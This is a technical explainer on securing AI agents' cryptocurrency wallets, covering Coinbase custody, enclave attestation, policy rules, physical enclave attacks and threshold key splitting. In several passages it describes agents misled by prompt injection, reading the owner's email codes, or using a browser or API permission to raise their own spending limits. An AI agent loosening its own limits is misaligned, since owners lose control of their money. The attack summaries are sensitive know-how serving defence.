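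The guidance classifies arrangements in between by who owns the value, where it is stored, whether the owner interacts directly with the payment system, and whether the intermediary has "total independent control" over the value. A firm that only adds a second signature to the owner's lacks that control, so FinCEN does not count it as a money transmitter. Coinbase for Agents is clearly on the hosted side because the owner has no key and Coinbase can move the tokens alone. Giving an agent more freedom to trade doesn't change this.

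Later proposals and legislation kept the distinction. In December 2020 FinCEN proposed that banks and exchanges report customers' transfers of more than $10,000 to or from unhosted wallets, but it had not adopted the rule by July 2025. That month the GENIUS Act, a federal law on stablecoins, was enacted. Its restrictions on who may issue and offer stablecoins do not apply to transactions made through a wallet that lets an individual keep custody of their own assets.

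### The five tests

**A misled agent.** The agent cannot send money to a stranger, which protects the user better than a daily cap alone would. It can still be tricked into a bad trade. Coinbase lists more than 900 trading pairs, and someone who holds a thinly traded token profits if agents buy it. With both limits set, the agent can put about 50 dollars a day into such a token, and it can usually recover some of the money by selling. Without the limits, it could put in the whole portfolio.

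**If an attacker copies the machine**, they get a token or an API key and can trade within the agent's permissions until the owner revokes it. Restricting the API key to known IP addresses would stop its use from elsewhere. If the owner is also logged in to Coinbase on that machine, the attacker may be able to act as the owner and withdraw everything.

The account does not protect its owner from a dishonest or compromised provider. Coinbase holds the keys and keeps the ledger, so the owner depends on Coinbase's internal controls, its capital and, in the end, the courts.

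The owner changes the agent's limits on a settings page, and the agent's tools can read them but not change them. However, an agent that can also operate a web browser where the owner is logged in to Coinbase could raise the limits itself. A Coinbase employee with enough access could presumably change them too, and the owner has no independent way to prevent this.

**If the provider goes offline**, the owner has no key to move the 1,000 USDC and has to wait. Binance customers waited a little over two days, while Celsius customers waited more than a year and a half for their first payouts from the bankruptcy.

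## Keys in secure hardware: Coinbase's developer wallets

Coinbase also offers wallets to developers, separately from its exchange accounts. Each wallet is an account on the blockchain with its own private key, so the owner's 1,000 USDC sits at its own address rather than in a pool with other customers' money. Coinbase runs the software that uses the key, but designed it so that Coinbase staff cannot read the key. Cohler, Nickerson and Kim (2025) announced the current version in *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)*. It replaced an earlier design that split each key among several parties. Since February 2026 the same infrastructure has also served Agentic Wallets, a packaged version for AI assistants.

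### Enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave is a sealed-off computer inside another computer. Coinbase uses Nitro Enclaves from AWS, Amazon's cloud company. A Nitro Enclave has its own memory and processors but no disk or network connection. It exchanges data with the surrounding server through a single local channel, and even an administrator with full rights on that server cannot log in to it.

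Isolation protects keys only if the enclave is running the right program. An intruder who could start an enclave with a program that prints private keys would not need to break into one. Attestation guards against this. When an enclave starts, AWS's hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into separate ones, computes hashes of the enclave's code, called measurements. Changing a single line of the code changes the measurements. The program can then request an attestation document from the hypervisor, which is a signed statement of the measurements.

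AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six measurements. Three cover the whole image file, the operating system kernel and the application. The others identify the server hosting the enclave, the server's access role and the certificate that signed the image. If an operator starts the enclave in debug mode, the code measurements are zeros, so they cannot match those of the approved enclave.

An attestation document has no effect unless a service checks it and refuses access to programs that fail. In Coinbase's design, AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) does this. Coinbase encrypts each account's private key with a separate data key, and encrypts the data keys with a master key in KMS, so a stolen database of encrypted account keys is useless by itself. AWS customers can write measurements into the master key's access policy so that KMS decrypts only for an enclave running the approved code.

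### One 20 USDC payment through the enclave

The agent's program holds two credentials. An API key identifies it to Coinbase's ordinary servers. A Wallet Secret identifies it to the enclave. The Wallet Secret is itself a private key, but it controls no blockchain account and can only sign requests. To pay the translator 20 USDC:

1. The program describes the transaction and signs the request with the Wallet Secret.
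2. Coinbase's servers check the API key and pass the request into the enclave through the local channel.
3. The enclave checks the Wallet Secret's signature. An intruder on Coinbase's ordinary servers could block the request, but could not forge one without that secret.
4. The enclave sends KMS an encrypted data key and an attestation document. KMS compares the measurements with its access policy and decrypts the data key. According to AWS, it does not return the result in readable form but encrypts it to a public key in the attestation document. The server that relays the answer therefore learns nothing, and the enclave uses the data key to unlock the account's private key.
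5. The enclave makes sure that the owner's policy allows the payment.
6. The enclave signs the transaction and returns only the result. Coinbase can also submit it to the network.

The work inside the enclave typically takes less than 200 milliseconds. The account key never exists in readable form on the agent's machine or on Coinbase's ordinary servers.

### Writing the owner's limits as rules

A policy is a list of rules. Each rule covers one kind of request, sets conditions, and accepts or rejects requests that meet them. The conditions in Coinbase's *Policy Engine* reference include the recipient, the network, the amount of ether, the function a transaction calls and the dollar value it moves.

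The address condition checks only the transaction's recipient, which for a USDC payment is the USDC contract. An owner who lists the three payees there blocks every USDC payment, and one who lists only the USDC contract allows payments to anybody. To restrict the payees, the owner needs another condition that decodes the transaction's data field, which contains the payee's address.

| What the agent asks for | The owner's rule |
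|---|---|
| Send a transaction | Accept if it is on Base, calls the USDC contract's transfer function, names one of the three payees and moves at most 50 USDC |
| Sign a transaction without sending it | Reject |
| Sign a text message or structured data | Reject |
| Sign a bare hash | Reject |
| Prepare or send a smart-contract account's operation | Reject |

Coinbase's example of a USDC limit describes a cap of 10,000 tokens and sets the value to 10000. USDC is counted in millionths of a token, so if the policy engine compares the raw number, that cap is one cent, and a 50 USDC cap would have to be entered as 50000000. Coinbase has since added a simulation tool that shows how the current policies would treat a request without signing anything, and an owner should test a few payments in it.

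The four rejections matter as much as the acceptance because, under the current rules, Coinbase accepts a request if no policy has a rule for that kind of operation. An older version of the documentation, Coinbase's *Policy Engine* overview, listed rejection as the default, so an owner who learned the system in the summer of 2026 could easily leave some operations unrestricted.

Signing bare hashes is the most dangerous gap in the policy engine's checks. A wallet signs an Ethereum transaction by reducing it to a 32-byte hash and signing the hash. A thief could compute the hash of a transaction that sends all 1,000 USDC to a stranger and ask the enclave to sign it, and the policy engine would have no payee or amount to check. Coinbase doesn't support conditions on hash signing, so the owner can only allow all of it or none.

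x402 payments use structured data. If the data supplier charges through x402, the owner has to replace the rule that rejects structured data with one that checks the contract, payee and amount in the signed fields.

The rules above don't include the daily limit, because every documented condition applies to a single transaction and ignores past payments. The agent could pay the translator 50 USDC twenty times in a few minutes and empty the wallet. Coinbase's x402 software can keep a rolling total, but only on the client, where anyone who controls the agent's machine can remove it. A crude workaround is for the owner to keep only one day's budget in the wallet and top it up each morning. Coinbase's smart-contract accounts can also carry a spending limit that the chain enforces.

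For an agent that handles many tokens, the dollar-value condition is more useful than a USDC rule. It counts every asset a transaction moves or exposes, and would have caught Lobstar Wilde's transfer if the engine could price the token. Coinbase's *EVM Policies* notes that the engine evaluates this condition only on live networks, so developers can't check whether it works on a test chain.

### Who can loosen them

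The owner can edit policies on Coinbase's developer website or through the API. Editing through the API requires a key with the permission "Manage (modify policies)". Coinbase's *Update policy* reference lists no requirement for a Wallet Secret, so the credential that authorises payments does not protect the limits on them. If the agent's API key includes this permission, a misled agent or someone who steals the key can raise the 50 USDC cap or add a payee. The agent's key should therefore lack this permission, and the owner should keep the key that has it on a different machine.

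Coinbase has also introduced a way to pause a policy, either indefinitely or until a set time within 30 days. The policy's restrictions do not apply during the pause. Pausing is useful when a rule blocks legitimate work, but an owner who checks only that the right rules exist could miss that they are not being enforced. The feature is available only in projects where someone has enabled it.

A policy for a whole project can also conflict with a policy for a single account. If a project rule accepts payments of up to 500 USDC and an account rule rejects anything above 50, the project rule takes precedence and the agent can pay 500. A firm with several agents should therefore keep project-level rules for accepting payments narrow.

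### What a thief gets from a copied agent

An attacker who copies a Coinbase agent gets the API key and the Wallet Secret, but not the account key. The enclave can't distinguish the attacker's requests from the agent's, so the attacker can request any payment the policy allows, from any computer unless other access controls prevent it. Without a policy, the attacker could take the whole balance, but the rules in the table allow only payments of up to 50 USDC to the three payees, which are of little use to an attacker who isn't one of them.

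The owner can end the theft by replacing the Wallet Secret, without moving the money to a new account.

This protection has two limits. First, Coinbase says a single Wallet Secret opens all of a developer's accounts, so if a firm runs ten agents under one secret, a leak from one machine exposes all ten accounts, although each account's policy still applies. Second, the developer can export private keys using an API key with export permission. If the agent's API key has that permission, an attacker who obtains it and the Wallet Secret can export the account key and sign without the enclave or its policy. The claim that a copied agent cannot reveal the account key therefore holds only while the owner leaves this permission off.

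### What outsiders can check

In AWS's account of the design, "external parties, such as AWS KMS" can verify the measurements. To do the same, a customer would need the source code, a way to build it that produces an identical file every time, and an attestation document from the enclave handling the requests. Turnkey, a competing wallet provider, notes that an attestation document is essentially a signed message. It proves that a program with a certain hash is running, but an outsider learns little from this unless other people can rebuild the program from source and get the same hash.

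AWS's article describes Coinbase's enclave images as reproducible but doesn't include the signing program's source code or the expected measurements. Coinbase's *Security* page doesn't mention attestation. On this evidence, Amazon's key service can verify the attestation, but customers have to trust Coinbase about what the program does.

Other providers go further. Turnkey's *Verifiable Foundations* describes an open-source operating system for enclaves and a manifest that identifies the application running on it, so that anyone can check both. This doesn't remove the need for trust either, because someone still has to read the code. AWS points out that reproducible builds show that a firm runs the code it claims to run, but don't stop it from building the wrong thing.

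### Amazon, Coinbase and the holder of the credential

The owner relies on Amazon for the whole attestation, because AWS supplies the isolation, signs the measurements and checks them through its key service. A failure at that one company could therefore undo every step. Independent hardware would not remove the risk of someone physically breaking the isolation, as researchers have done with Intel and AMD enclaves.

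Coinbase writes the signing program and decides which program KMS should accept. An intruder who could change the master key's access policy might approve a program that leaks keys, and attestation would not prevent this because the malicious program would match the policy. Coinbase keeps the signer in a dedicated AWS account with a single permitted client, and altering that setup requires changes to several layers of access control.

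The access policy can name the exact image, in which case every software update needs a new policy. If it names only the signing certificate, any program signed with that certificate passes, so the holder of the signing key can release new code without touching KMS. AWS recommends combining the certificate with the server's access role for flexibility. Its article on Coinbase suggests that the policy is tied to a specific image but doesn't give the policy itself. The release process is the obvious concern after the Binance theft, in which attackers reached wallet engineers' devices.

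Cohler and colleagues promise that spending rules are enforced "at the enclave layer", even after a credential theft. AWS says more vaguely that the signer "validates that these rules are evaluated". The enclave has no permanent storage, so the rules must come from outside, and neither account explains how the enclave checks that they are current. Market prices raise the same problem. KMS is the only outside service the enclave can contact, so Coinbase's other systems presumably supply the prices needed to apply a dollar limit. A fixed USDC cap needs no market price, because the amount is in the transaction itself.

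A developer who loses the Wallet Secret can delete it and generate a new one on Coinbase's website. This can save owners from losing access to their wallets, but it means the enclave will accept a new credential from someone who cannot produce the old one. An intruder who controls the website or the developer's login could therefore install their own secret, unless the enclave requires proof that Coinbase's own systems cannot supply. Coinbase recommends a physical security key or a passkey as a second factor, and advises against text messages.

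The remaining trusted party is whoever holds the credential. In an automated set-up that is usually the agent's own server.

### Agentic Wallets

*Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) presented the packaged version on 11 February 2026, with limits per transaction and per session. The user signs in with a six-digit code sent by email and needs no API key. Of the two variants, the command-line version lets an agent send money, trade and pay for x402 services. According to Coinbase, the agent in the MCP version can only find and pay for x402 services, and only the user can send money elsewhere or change the limits.

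That restriction is weaker than a payee list. Coinbase lets anyone set up an x402 service, and agents can pay any compatible one. An attacker who can't persuade the agent to send money to an address can try to sell it something worthless. Coinbase no longer lists services in its directory if their descriptions pose a prompt-injection risk, which helps against cruder attempts. The spending cap limits the loss, and the user sets it by hand in the wallet's own window. A session cap of 50 USDC matches the owner's daily budget only if the agent can't start another session that day.

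Email sign-in is the weak point. In its instructions for the command-line version, Coinbase notes that an agent with access to the user's email can read the sign-in code, which is convenient when the agent runs unattended. But an agent that reads invoices already has access to that inbox, and so does anyone who takes over the agent. If the inbox also gives access to the window where the user sets the limits, an agent that can operate a browser may be able to raise its own cap. Using a separate email address that the agent cannot read is an easy precaution.

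### Is it "non-custodial"?

Reppel and Nickerson call these wallets "non-custodial" and promise "true self-custody". Coinbase also tells users that the product is not custodial, because they control the wallet through their email. On another page, Coinbase lists as a security feature that private keys "stay in Coinbase infrastructure". Both statements can be true, since one is about who may authorise a payment and the other is about where the key is. But this arrangement is quite different from one in which owners keep the key themselves.

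Key export is the best argument for the label. Developers can export their account's private key, and Coinbase encrypts the transfer end to end between the enclave and the developer's software. The owner can then use the same address in any other wallet. If Coinbase went bankrupt, the 1,000 USDC would be at the owner's address rather than among creditors' claims, provided the owner could still access the key.

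That proviso matters during an outage. The account key is encrypted, and only the enclave and KMS together can decrypt it, so the owner can neither sign nor export while either is down. An owner who exported the key beforehand can carry on elsewhere within minutes. Otherwise the owner has to wait, much like a Binance customer during the freeze. However, the policy does not apply to the exported copy.

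Coinbase can also refuse to process payments. It screens all transfers against the US sanctions list and blocks those to listed addresses before they reach the chain. Its agent wallets also block interactions that Coinbase considers high-risk. An owner who has exported the key can send a blocked payment through another service, though the law may still forbid it. Without an exported key, the owner needs Coinbase's cooperation for every payment, including moving the money out.

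"Non-custodial" is therefore a fair description for an owner who has exported the key and stored it safely. Other owners can export their keys only if Coinbase is online and willing to let them. Coinbase fares better on FinCEN's question of whether the provider has total independent control. If the enclave works as described, Coinbase cannot move the money without a request signed by the developer, but the customer cannot verify from the published material that the enclave works this way.

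### MetaMask's server wallet

MetaMask's Agent Wallet is similar. In its server mode, according to MetaMask's *Architecture*, keys stay in a secure enclave and "You retain self-custody". It has a rolling 24-hour cap on outgoing funds, whereas Coinbase's policy engine has no daily limit. The service can also simulate each transaction and scan it for known threats. If it flags a transaction, or the policy requires a second factor, the request waits until the owner approves it in MetaMask's phone app or by email, depending on how they signed in. Phone approval is safer if the agent reads the owner's email. In a second mode, the owner supplies the wallet's secret recovery phrase, which puts the key on the agent's machine, and these trading policies don't apply.

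MetaMask's *Design server wallets for AI agents with ERC-8004* (2025), a reference design that names AWS Nitro as an example of an enclave, treats the policy engine as the enclave's main benefit for agents. This is because a secret that can command the enclave is as sensitive as the key if nothing restricts how the secret is used. In the design's export procedure, the enclave returns the account key encrypted so that the agent's credential can decrypt it. A thief with the credential could therefore obtain the key unless the policy blocks the export.

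### The five tests

A misled agent cannot send money from the Coinbase developer wallet to an unapproved payee if the owner has written the payee rule correctly and closed off the other ways of signing. It can still overpay the three approved payees, and without a daily total it could send them the entire 1,000 USDC in one afternoon. MetaMask's rolling cap would limit that loss to 50 USDC a day.

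An attacker who copies the agent's machine can request the same payments as the agent until the owner replaces the credential. The account key stays in the enclave as long as the copied API key cannot export it. Secure hardware improves most over an agent-held key on this test.

The protection against a dishonest provider is partial. A rogue employee with access only to Coinbase's ordinary servers should not be able to take the money, but someone who controls both the release process and the master key's access policy probably could. Customers can't identify a comparable barrier in the exchange account, but the company owes them their balance.

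The agent or a thief can use an API key to change the rules, including the limit, only if the key has the policy permission, which is set with a checkbox. They don't also need the Wallet Secret. The owner must also trust Coinbase not to alter or bypass the rules.

If Coinbase goes offline, an owner with an exported key can move the 1,000 USDC immediately, paying the network fee in ether. An owner without a copy has to wait until Coinbase's signer and Amazon's key service are both running again.

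## Physical attacks on secure hardware: WireTap and TEE.fail

Coinbase's enclaves run only on Amazon's computers, while Intel and AMD build isolation into server processors that anyone can buy. Intel's SGX isolates part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the isolated memory to keep the machine's operator from reading it. Attestations carry a signature that can be traced to the manufacturer. Several blockchain networks have relied on these features to keep secrets on computers that strangers operate.

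In autumn 2025, overlapping research teams demonstrated two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a machine could use less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secrets from its secure enclave. An owner whose agent's key is in such an enclave therefore needs to know who can physically access the machine.

### Two attacks on encrypted memory

Both attacks place a device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot, where it records the encrypted data moving to and from the processor. The attacker has to open the machine and control its system software. A server's operator has the access and time to do both, while an intruder in a data centre would struggle to do either.

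| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| Hardware attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| What the researchers extracted | An SGX attestation key | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
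| Systems tested | Phala, Secret, Crust, IntegriTEE | BuilderNet, Phala's dstack, Secret, Automata |

The times come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay from the first half of 2026 by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave.) Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. By either estimate, someone who already controls the software could carry out the attack in one unsupervised visit.

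In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts with hobbyist tools. A third attack from the same period, Battering RAM, needs less than $50 of equipment, according to The Hacker News (2025). It interferes with memory addresses instead of only observing memory traffic.

Researchers used both attacks against blockchain systems. In the WireTap work, they joined Secret's test network with a forged attestation, and the network sent them the seed that protects its confidential data. In the TEE.fail work, Chuang and colleagues extracted a Secret node's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key that all the network's validators share, without forging an attestation. They also broke the protection of applications that run on dstack, Phala's toolkit for deploying software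 in TDX, and passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own.

BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, is the disputed case. Chuang and colleagues report that a malicious operator could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. Flashbots, a company behind BuilderNet, replied that the researchers had attacked a non-production instance in a lab, and that the production system restricts operators to avoid such attacks. Both accounts can be right, because the hardware failed in the test and BuilderNet depends in production on choosing its operators carefully.

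### Why equal data should not look equal

The weakness lies in how the processors encrypt memory. Intel (2025) explains that, for a given key, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. Someone who watches the memory over time can't read the data directly, but can see when an earlier value returns to the same address.

Encrypted memory can leak information when a program handles a small set of predictable values and each value is always encrypted the same way. Suppose a shopkeeper records each day's best-selling item in a private code, using the same symbol for the same item every time. A rival learns nothing from one page, but can tell from all the pages which days had the same best-seller. Finding out the item for one of those days then reveals it for the others. Signing software often handles a small set of predictable values, and the order in which it uses them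 depends on the secret key.

Intel's paper rates protection against a physical attacker as partial for confidentiality and absent for replay, in which the attacker puts old data back into memory. The encryption works best against someone who sees the encrypted data once, for example after stealing a memory module.

A stronger design would make the encrypted result different at every write. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers had better protection of this kind, but Intel gave it up on servers to expand protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Software can mix random values into its data, but this takes extra storage. Intel has told the researchers that microcode updates, the usual way to repair a processor after sale, cannot change the encryption engine. The affected servers will therefore stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

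### Why an attestation key is worth more than a wallet key

A stolen wallet key exposes one account, and the owner can see the loss on the ledger.

An attestation key is used to sign statements about which software is running in a secure enclave. Someone who steals the key can sign a statement that approved code is running in a genuine enclave when an ordinary program is running on an ordinary computer. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a machine with Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate". According to the Ritual essay, they then forged an attestation with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified at that status. A careful service would reject nonsensical measurements, but a thief can just as easily copy the measurements of an approved program.

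The danger to wallets depends on what a service releases after checking an attestation. A provider might store many customers' account keys encrypted and decrypt them for any genuine Intel enclave running its signing program. A thief with a way to reach that service could buy one server, extract its attestation key, and pose as the signing program to obtain the account keys for every wallet in the system. The thief could then sign payments without going through the provider's policy engine.

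The manufacturer can revoke a compromised machine's certificate, but only after someone discovers and reports the theft, which the thief has an incentive to hide.

An attacker can also steal a wallet's key without any forgery. On AMD's hardware, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a widely used implementation of ECDSA, the signature scheme ordinary Ethereum accounts use. An operator who did this to an enclave holding the agent's key could take the full 1,000 USDC, unless a smart contract capped the spending.

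### Intel and AMD call physical attacks out of scope

Neither manufacturer disputes the results. Intel (2025) said in a notice about WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption was never meant to stop an attacker with an interposer, and that it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the newer processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) places physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP and announces no mitigations.

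Intel had published the limitation in 2021, so the builders of enclave networks could have known about it. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many of these networks adopted enclaves to avoid trusting operators, and often argued that a physical attack would take a laboratory and expensive equipment. That argument fails when the attack costs $1,000. Intel offers an integrity mode on recent processors that helps against Battering RAM, but it doesn't remove the repeating patterns that WireTap and TEE.fail exploit.

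### A guarded data centre or a stranger's server

An unknown operator has the privacy and time to attack the hardware, and often a motive. Spending $1,000 on equipment to rob one wallet of 1,000 USDC makes little sense, but an operator who hosts a thousand such wallets could reuse the equipment to steal $1 million.

Some agents may already be exposed in this way. According to the Ritual essay, the TEE.fail paper lists ElizaOS, a framework for building AI agents, among the projects that rely on Automata. Automata is a service that checks attestations on the blockchain, and it accepted a forged one on a test network. According to the same essay, several projects that use Automata have further admission checks, so a forged attestation would not necessarily get an attacker into all of them.

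A large cloud company's data centre is much harder to attack. The essay describes Google's armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An insider would have to bring in equipment, install it on a running system and leave without anyone noticing. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends hosting the hardware with a party that has no reason to cheat either side, and names cloud providers as natural candidates.

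Guards don't protect against an order from a court or a government, which a cloud company may have to obey in secret. In a passage the essay quotes, Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, says the goal should be to make forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive, not to remove the need to trust the host. That standard seems reasonable for a wallet with 1,000 USDC but weak for a service holding billions.

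The guards also help only if the customer can tell that the enclave is in the building they protect. An ordinary Intel attestation identifies the processor and the code, but not the building. Someone could run Google's published firmware on a machine at home, and the attestation would look like one from Google's cloud.

### Why AWS Nitro is a different case

With AWS Nitro, which Coinbase uses, Amazon signs the attestation. Someone who buys an Intel server and extracts its key cannot produce an attestation with Amazon's signature, so Amazon's key service would refuse to decrypt anything for them. WireTap and TEE.fail therefore don't directly apply to Coinbase's developer wallets.

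This doesn't make Nitro stronger against physical attacks. According to the Ritual essay, Nitro lacks the memory encryption that Intel and AMD provide and offers no protection against an Amazon insider with physical access. An attacker who reached the machine might find it easier to attack than an Intel server.

| Where the enclave runs | Who could attack it physically | What the customer can check |
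|---|---|---|
| Intel or AMD processor, unknown operator | The operator, at any time | The processor and its code, unless someone has forged the attestation |
| Intel or AMD processor, known cloud | An insider who gets past the guards | The same, plus the location if the cloud vouches for it |
| AWS Nitro | An Amazon insider | The code, and that Amazon signed for it |

An owner who uses a Nitro-based wallet relies on Amazon's buildings and staff from the start. For most agent wallets, this is better than relying on a stranger's honesty, and it is easier to understand. The main drawback is dependence on one company, since only Amazon can issue a Nitro attestation.

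### Signed statements of who runs a machine

Since nobody can repair the processors already in service, the proposed remedies try to prove who operates them. They all rely on the manufacturer's certificate, which links an attestation key to the machine's identification number.

1. An organisation records the numbers of the machines it controls and signs a statement for each.
2. A customer's software, or the service that releases the wallet keys, checks an enclave's attestation in the usual way.
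3. It then compares the number in the manufacturer's certificate with the organisation's signed statements, and refuses any machine that is not among them.

A key stolen from a server outside the organisation fails the third check because its certificate carries that server's number. A key stolen from one of the organisation's own machines would pass, so the method works only if those machines are physically secure and the software that releases secrets performs the check.

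| Proposal | Who vouches for the machine | Hardware | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement | The owner, or a firm acting for it | Intel SGX and TDX | Draft standard, with tools partly released |
| Proof of Cloud | An alliance of independent organisations | Intel TDX and similar | Human inspections running, automated levels not deployed by mid-year |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, for its own machines | Intel, AMD and Arm | Public prototype |

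**Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement** is the closest to wide use. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, draft, July 2026) sets out its format. Each endorsement links one machine's number to a named owner, preferably identified by internet domain. Intel doesn't sign the endorsements, so customers have to decide whose signatures to accept.

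These statements can remain valid after they stop being true. Intel's tool makes them valid for five years by default, and the draft has no built-in way to revoke an individual statement. If a cloud company sold a server after one year, the old statement could remain valid for another four. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter validity periods and a factory reset whenever a machine changes hands, because the reset gives the machine a new number. A statement also identifies a machine's owner but doesn't describe the physical security around it.

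Reports differ on whether the tools have shipped. The Ritual essay found that they had not yet done so, while *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, September 2026) says Intel ships the system with its attestation software. An undated forum post by an Intel moderator, Benny_Intel, *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, falls between these accounts. It says the first version of the generator extracts machine numbers and that wider packaging will follow.

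With **Proof of Cloud**, alliance members verify in person that a particular machine is under a particular provider's control and record it in a shared registry, rather than relying on the operator's signature. Sakurai notes that additions need a majority vote. This makes a false entry harder, but inspecting every processor is slow and expensive. According to the essay, outsiders could not yet search the registry and smart contracts could not yet use it, which limits its value for a wallet that has to check a machine automatically.

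TEE Anchor, Sakurai's own design, lets each organisation issue certificates for its machines and revoke them through a published list. The extra check added about five milliseconds in tests. The design leaves customers to decide which organisations to trust, which is a harder problem than speed. Its threat model also excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines.

Some cloud services already offer similar assurance. Microsoft's Azure signs for the enclaves it hosts, and AMD can certify a special attestation key for a registered cloud company. According to the essay, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted its operators or began to do so afterwards. Secret now admits machines on Azure without manual approval, but other machines must be on an approved list or be admitted by a vote.

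### Newer attacks through software

Knowing who runs the building doesn't help if an attacker can extract the same secrets through software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, demonstrates such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The attack runs custom code on the security processor inside the chip and extracts the root seed behind the chip's attestation keys, without an interposer. It presumably requires extensive control of the host, so it is a greater concern with a dishonest operator than with a remote hacker, but cameras and guards would not detect it.

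The Ritual essay describes another software route called BadAML. When a virtual machine starts, the host supplies it with small programs that describe the hardware, and a malicious host can use these to read and change the protected memory. Edgeless Systems, a security company, reproduced the attack on an AMD server. This attack has a software remedy, unlike the weakness in memory encryption, because an enclave can measure those programs and include the measurements in its attestation.

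These attacks make it risky to keep complete copies of a wallet key on many machines. Running the same calculation on ten operators' machines makes a wrong answer easier to detect, since one honest operator can expose it. But if all ten enclaves hold the agent's full key, an attacker needs to break only one to take the 1,000 USDC. Some networks combine enclaves with split keys, so that a single compromised machine reveals only one share of the key.

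## Keys split among several parties: Circle, Lit Protocol and Multichain

Splitting a key among several machines avoids the single target created by keeping the whole key in one enclave. Each machine keeps a key share, and a thief with fewer than a set number of shares, called the threshold, cannot use them. The machines can sign a payment together without rebuilding the key, and the result looks like any other signature on the blockchain. Providers call this multi-party computation, or MPC.

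How well a split key protects an agent's 1,000 USDC depends on who holds the shares. Circle keeps both shares of each agent wallet's key on its own servers. Lit Protocol, a signing service for developers, stopped splitting keys in 2026. Multichain's users lost more than $125 million in 2023, and its team said its nodes ran in one person's cloud account.

### Splitting the key 5 into three shares

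A real private key has up to 78 digits, but the method works the same way with small numbers. Arithmetic modulo 17 keeps only the remainder after division by 17, so 20 becomes 3, just as 15:00 becomes 3 on a twelve-hour clock.

Suppose the private key is 5. The owner picks a random slope, 3, which gives the line f(x) = 5 + 3x. The key is the line's height at x = 0, and each of three parties receives the height at a different nonzero x.

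| Party | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 + 3 × 1 | 8 |
| Second | 5 + 3 × 2 | 11 |
| Third | 5 + 3 × 3 | 14 |

Any two parties can recover the key because two points determine a line. For example, the line rises from 8 at the first party to 14 at the third, which is two steps of 3 each. The key is one step before the first party, so it is 8 minus 3, or 5.

A single share reveals nothing about the key. The first party knows that the line has height 8 at x = 1, but a line through that point exists for every key from 0 to 16. For example, a key of 5 would mean a slope of 3, and a key of 6 a slope of 2. Since the owner chose the slope at random, the share doesn't make any of these keys more likely. Higher thresholds need a curve with more random terms. A three-of-five split uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

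The first and third parties can also recover the key from a weighted sum of their shares, 8 and 14. Their weights are 10 and 8, so the sum is 10 × 8 + 8 × 14 = 192. Dividing by 17 leaves a remainder of 5, which is the key. The weights depend only on which parties take part, so they don't need to be secret.

An owner who splits a key this way has seen it and might keep a copy. Distributed key generation avoids this problem by having each party pick a line and send every other party one point on it. If the three lines are 1 + 2x, 6 + 9x and 15 + 9x, the first party ends up with 3, 15 and 7, which add up to 25, or 8 modulo 17. The lines add up to 5 + 3x modulo 17, but no party has seen the other two lines in full, so nobody knows that the key is 5.

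### Signing without rebuilding the key

If the parties rebuilt the key for each payment, the machine that rebuilt it could keep a copy. A threshold signature avoids rebuilding the key. The simplest case uses the Schnorr signature, which newer Bitcoin addresses use. Its formula is s = k + ed, where d is the private key, k is a random number generated for each signature, and e is a public number computed from the message and other public values.

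Signing only multiplies the key by a public number, e, and adds a random number, so each party can compute its part alone. Suppose e is 6 and the first and third parties sign, picking the random numbers 4 and 9.

| Modulo 17 | First party | Third party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share × weight | 8 × 10 = 12 | 14 × 8 = 10 | 5, the key |
| Random number | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Partial signature | 4 + 6 × 12 = 8 | 9 + 6 × 10 = 1 | 9 |

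The parties send each other only the last row. A lone signer with the key 5 and the random number 13 would compute 13 + 6 × 5 = 43, which also leaves a remainder of 9. The random numbers hide the shares, so nobody learns the total in the first row. Real protocols also require the parties to commit to their random numbers in advance, because a dishonest party who chose last could exploit the others' choices.

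*Enabling Threshold Custody for the Lightning Network with Nested Threshold Multi-Signatures* (Gerhart, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) describes threshold signatures as routine for bitcoin held on the blockchain, but says that Lightning, a faster payment network built on Bitcoin, still relies on single online keys.

Ordinary Ethereum accounts use ECDSA, which is harder to split because signing multiplies the private key by another secret. The formula is s = k⁻¹(h + rd), where d is the private key, k is a secret number, h is the hash of the transaction, r is a public number derived from k, and k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k. If one party holds a and u and the other holds b and v, with k⁻¹ = a + b and d = u + v, then the product k⁻¹d is au + av + bu + bv. The first party can compute au alone and the second can compute bv, but av and bu each require a secret from both parties.

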